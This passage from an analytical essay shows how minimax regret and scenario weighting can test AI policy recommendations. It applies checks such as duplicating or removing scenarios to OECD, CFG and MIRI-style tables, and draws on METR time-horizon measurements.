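| OECD's four paths | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | Accelerate and Hedge tie | Hedge |
| Xavier's three conditions | 0, 2/3, 1/3 | Prepare | Prepare |
| CFG's five scenarios | 1/5, 1/5, 3/5 | Prepare | Hedge |

Minimax regret gives the same answer for the OECD and CFG lists because both contain all three kinds of future. Xavier's conditions have no plateau, so Prepare is the best choice under both rules. Prepare would also have the highest average on the OECD list if the OECD's continued path counted as Rapid instead of Steady. There is a decent case for that change, since AI systems on that path can do many month-long professional tasks by 2030.

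### Regret in AI policy studies

A search in October 2026 found no published AI policy study that calculates regret over a list of scenarios, let alone one that tests whether its choice of scenarios affects the result. Britain's electricity planning and Manski's work on climate policy are still the better models.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) does set out payoffs mathematically, but uses them to work out each player's most likely actions in the race towards AGI, which it models as a series of games. In the final version of the game, risks such as misuse and misalignment accumulate, which can make cooperation worthwhile. This approach suits columns that are really another government's decisions, such as "China races ahead". In a game, China's choice depends on what the United States does, whereas a minimax-regret table treats it as independent.

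The ratings from Barnett and Scher come closest to a table that an analyst could test.

| Risk | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The columns are kinds of harm, not scenarios, but the arithmetic is the same. If we treat the rows as options, the halt is at least as good as every alternative in every column, so its regret is always zero. Listing a risk twice, dropping one or changing the weights can't make another option better than the halt.

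The halt's lead depends on what the table omits. Barnett and Scher list slow benefits and difficulty of implementation among the halt's drawbacks but rate neither. Suppose Low, Mid and High score 1, 2 and 3, and the analyst adds a column for delayed benefits in which the halt is High and Light-Touch is Low. The halt now has a regret of 2. Each of the other three options already has a regret of 2 in some column, the largest a three-point scale allows, so all four tie. A critic of the halt should therefore argue about the missing column or the ratings instead of the weights.

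### Six checks, in order

The cheap checks come first, because the later ones need new scores.

1. Rebuild the payoff table. The analyst needs every option, every scenario and a score for each pair, all on the same scale. The analysis fails if scores are missing or if the table doesn't reproduce the published recommendation.
2. Double each scenario in turn. This needs only the table and the decision rule. The analysis fails if the recommendation changes. Under minimax regret a change means that somebody has made an arithmetic mistake or used a tie-breaker that counts copies.
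3. Measure distances before merging. This needs the regrets in each separate scenario. A merge fails if any option's regret differs between the two scenarios by at least the margin.
4. Leave out each scenario, and each group of near-duplicates together. This needs only the table. A change identifies a deciding scenario, which isn't an error in itself. The analysis fails if its authors can't defend that scenario's place on the list and its scores.
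5. Subdivide the deciding scenarios by the most disputed assumption. This needs new scores, preferably from people on both sides of the dispute. The analysis fails if the choice changes under scores that both sides find credible.
6. Report the margin and the break-even weights. These need no new scores, but the analyst does need an estimate of the scoring error. The recommendation is fragile if that error could close the margin, or if well-informed people hold probabilities on both sides of a break-even weight.

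Measuring distances comes before leaving scenarios out because it finds the near-duplicates that the analyst has to drop together.

The rebuilding step is trivial for the AI strategy table because all nine payoffs are public. The other results come from the earlier calculations. The equal-weight average fails the doubling test for every column, and minimax regret passes it. No pair of scenarios passes the distance test, not even the closest pair, Plateau and Steady. Plateau and Rapid progress are the deciding scenarios, so they are the two to subdivide.

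The most disputed assumption about Rapid progress is whether advanced AI is safe by default. Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon. One of CFG's nine questions is whether a reliable alignment method exists. The OECD's four paths describe what AI systems can do but not whether anyone can control them, so an analyst who borrows the accelerated path puts safe and unsafe progress in the same column. Separating them moved the minimax-regret choice from Hedge to Prepare, and then also dividing Plateau into a boom and a slump moved it back to Hedge.

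A fair summary for the minister is that Hedge has the smallest worst-case shortfall, by 3 points on a ten-point scale, but Prepare wins if the government can rule out a plateau or if Hedge would be more than 8 points behind the best option when AI is dangerous. A minister who prefers averages needs the break-even weights instead. If Plateau and Steady are equally likely, Hedge has the best average only when the probability of rapid progress is between about 29 and 41 percent.

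CFG used judgement to do something like the distance check. It asked whether changing one answer within a group of similar futures would alter the policy implications or make only a minor difference. CFG also gave Arms Race two endings after experts suggested that rivalry might settle into long-term polarisation instead of open conflict.

CFG made a riskier choice when it left out futures with powerful open-weight models (ones that anyone can download and run) but no large-scale misuse. It says it did this "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers and it wanted a manageable list. That is reasonable for a set of stories meant to start a discussion, but it would bias a regret calculation for a law restricting open models, because such a law would look worst in the omitted futures.

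### When there is only a narrative

The OECD and CFG scenarios, like many strategy papers, are narratives that don't give payoffs for particular strategies. The best remedy is to ask the authors for payoffs. If they won't provide any, the analyst can ask two people to read the document separately and each fill in a payoff table. If their tables lead to different choices, the narrative doesn't determine which strategy is best.

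Rankings are easier to extract from prose than scores, but they aren't enough to apply either rule. Suppose Hedge's payoff under Rapid progress is 1 instead of 5. Hedge still ranks between Accelerate at 0 and Prepare at 10, but its maximum regret rises from 5 to 9, and Prepare becomes the minimax regret choice. A text that says only that Hedge is "second best if progress is rapid" is therefore compatible with either recommendation.

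Ranges are more useful. If the readers can fix every payoff to within half a point, Hedge's maximum regret is at most 6 and Prepare's is at least 7, so Hedge still has the lower maximum regret. If they can only get within one point, for example because they can't decide whether a paragraph describes a 4 or a 6, Hedge's could be as high as 7 and Prepare's as low as 6, so the 3-point margin between them doesn't settle which is lower. Rankings are enough only when one option is at least as good as all the others in every scenario, as the halt is in MIRI's ratings.

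Verbal claims about robustness often depend on an unstated count of scenarios. For example, "the strategy works in most scenarios" could mean that its regret is 4 or less in more than half of them.

| Claim | Original list | Second Plateau | Second Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works in most scenarios | All three strategies | Accelerate and Hedge | Prepare |
| Is best in most scenarios | Accelerate | Accelerate | None |
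| Is never more than 5 points behind the best | Hedge | Hedge | Hedge |

On the original list, each of the three strategies works in most scenarios. If Rapid progress is listed twice, only Prepare does. The duplicate doesn't affect the claim that Hedge is never far behind, because it is about maximum regret. That claim does depend on the list including every scenario in which Hedge does badly.

An analyst who reads "works in most scenarios" should therefore ask what counts as working, which scenarios the strategy fails in and how badly, and how the scenarios were chosen. The second question matters most. Accelerate works in two of the three scenarios here but scores 0 in the other, which a government would want to know before adopting it.

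Xavier calls for governance that stays robust "across multiple plausible AI futures". Duplicate scenarios don't threaten this claim because it isn't about most futures, but he gives no payoffs and says he hasn't tested the framework empirically. The idea has some merit because his proposed controls tighten automatically when AI systems show certain abilities, so they should impose little burden if progress is slow. The framework is probably weakest if progress is fast. He suggests reviewing the rules every quarter or every six months. Under the OECD's continued path, the length of software task AI can complete doubles every seven months, so it would grow by about 80 percent between half-yearly reviews. An analyst could estimate regret by working out how much burden the framework would impose under a stall and how much harm could occur between reviews under acceleration.

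Sarma and colleagues write that planning for harder scenarios often produces tools that also serve well in easier ones. This may be true of a cheap emergency plan, but it isn't true of Prepare, which is the best strategy under Rapid progress but trails Accelerate by 8 points under Plateau. Because "often" allows for exceptions, testing the claim for a particular strategy requires calculating its regret in the easy scenarios.

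### Removing a scenario because of evidence

All these tests treat the list of scenarios as given, but events sometimes contradict a scenario. The OECD's stalled path is a good example because it includes a number. The most advanced systems plateau soon after 2025, and in mid-2030 they can complete, with a 50 percent success rate, software tasks that take a human expert about four hours. Hobbs and colleagues got this figure by assuming that AI would stop at double the 137 minutes they took as the current level.

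METR, the research organisation whose measurements the OECD used, has since reported much longer time horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, but the 12-hour result is already three times the OECD's figure for 2030.

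The choice of starting point doesn't explain the difference. The OECD paper also reports a result of 217 minutes for GPT-5, a model from August 2025. Doubling that gives a plateau of about seven hours, which is still too low. Nor does a change in METR's methods, since its revised tests in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-5 at 214 minutes. (A later correction lowered some recent results by up to 20 percent, which isn't enough to matter here.)

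An analyst can therefore remove the stalled path as the OECD described it, but not every kind of plateau. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then stop. In one of their variants, general progress largely stalls while AI agents still get better at complex work in fields with plenty of training data, such as software engineering. Results on METR's software tasks can't rule out this variant, but broader measures make it less plausible. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the organization's index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 150 for GPT-5 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

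Removing the stalled path reduces the equal-weight share for slower progress from a half to a third, exactly as Xavier's three conditions do. An analyst who removes the path because of METR's results has learned something about AI, and so has grounds for treating the new recommendation as better informed. Merging "stalls" and "slows" under the heading "slower progress" only renames two columns, so it gives no such grounds. In both cases, the analyst should show the recommendation before and after the change.

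Equal weights on the three remaining paths would still ignore part of the evidence. Worked back to May 2026, the OECD's figures for 2030 imply tasks of only about five hours even on the accelerated path, or about nine if that path starts from GPT-5's result. The measured figure was at least 16 hours. Progress in software has therefore outpaced all four paths, and this counts against the slowed path as well as the stalled one. It doesn't disprove the slowed path, because Hobbs and colleagues call their projections illustrative, but an analyst who averages should now give that path less weight than the accelerated one.

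It helps to decide in advance what evidence would justify revising or discarding a scenario. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revise the assumptions behind longer timelines once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. A 16-hour task is about two working days, so by that test the May 2026 results rule out an early stall but don't yet require planners to give up longer timelines. Writing the test down beforehand also makes it harder for planners to discard a scenario because it favours a strategy they dislike.

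The evidence doesn't justify removing Plateau from the AI strategy table, because a later plateau remains possible. Removing it would switch the choice from Hedge to Prepare under both rules. The analyst should instead replace the column with one for a plateau after 2027 and score the options again, since missing safeguards would do more harm with more capable systems, even if progress then stopped. Hedge remains the minimax-regret choice if it is no more than 5 points behind the best option in the new column and Prepare is more than 5 points behind. Prepare was 8 points behind in the old column, so rescoring would have to close more than a third of that gap to change the recommendation.
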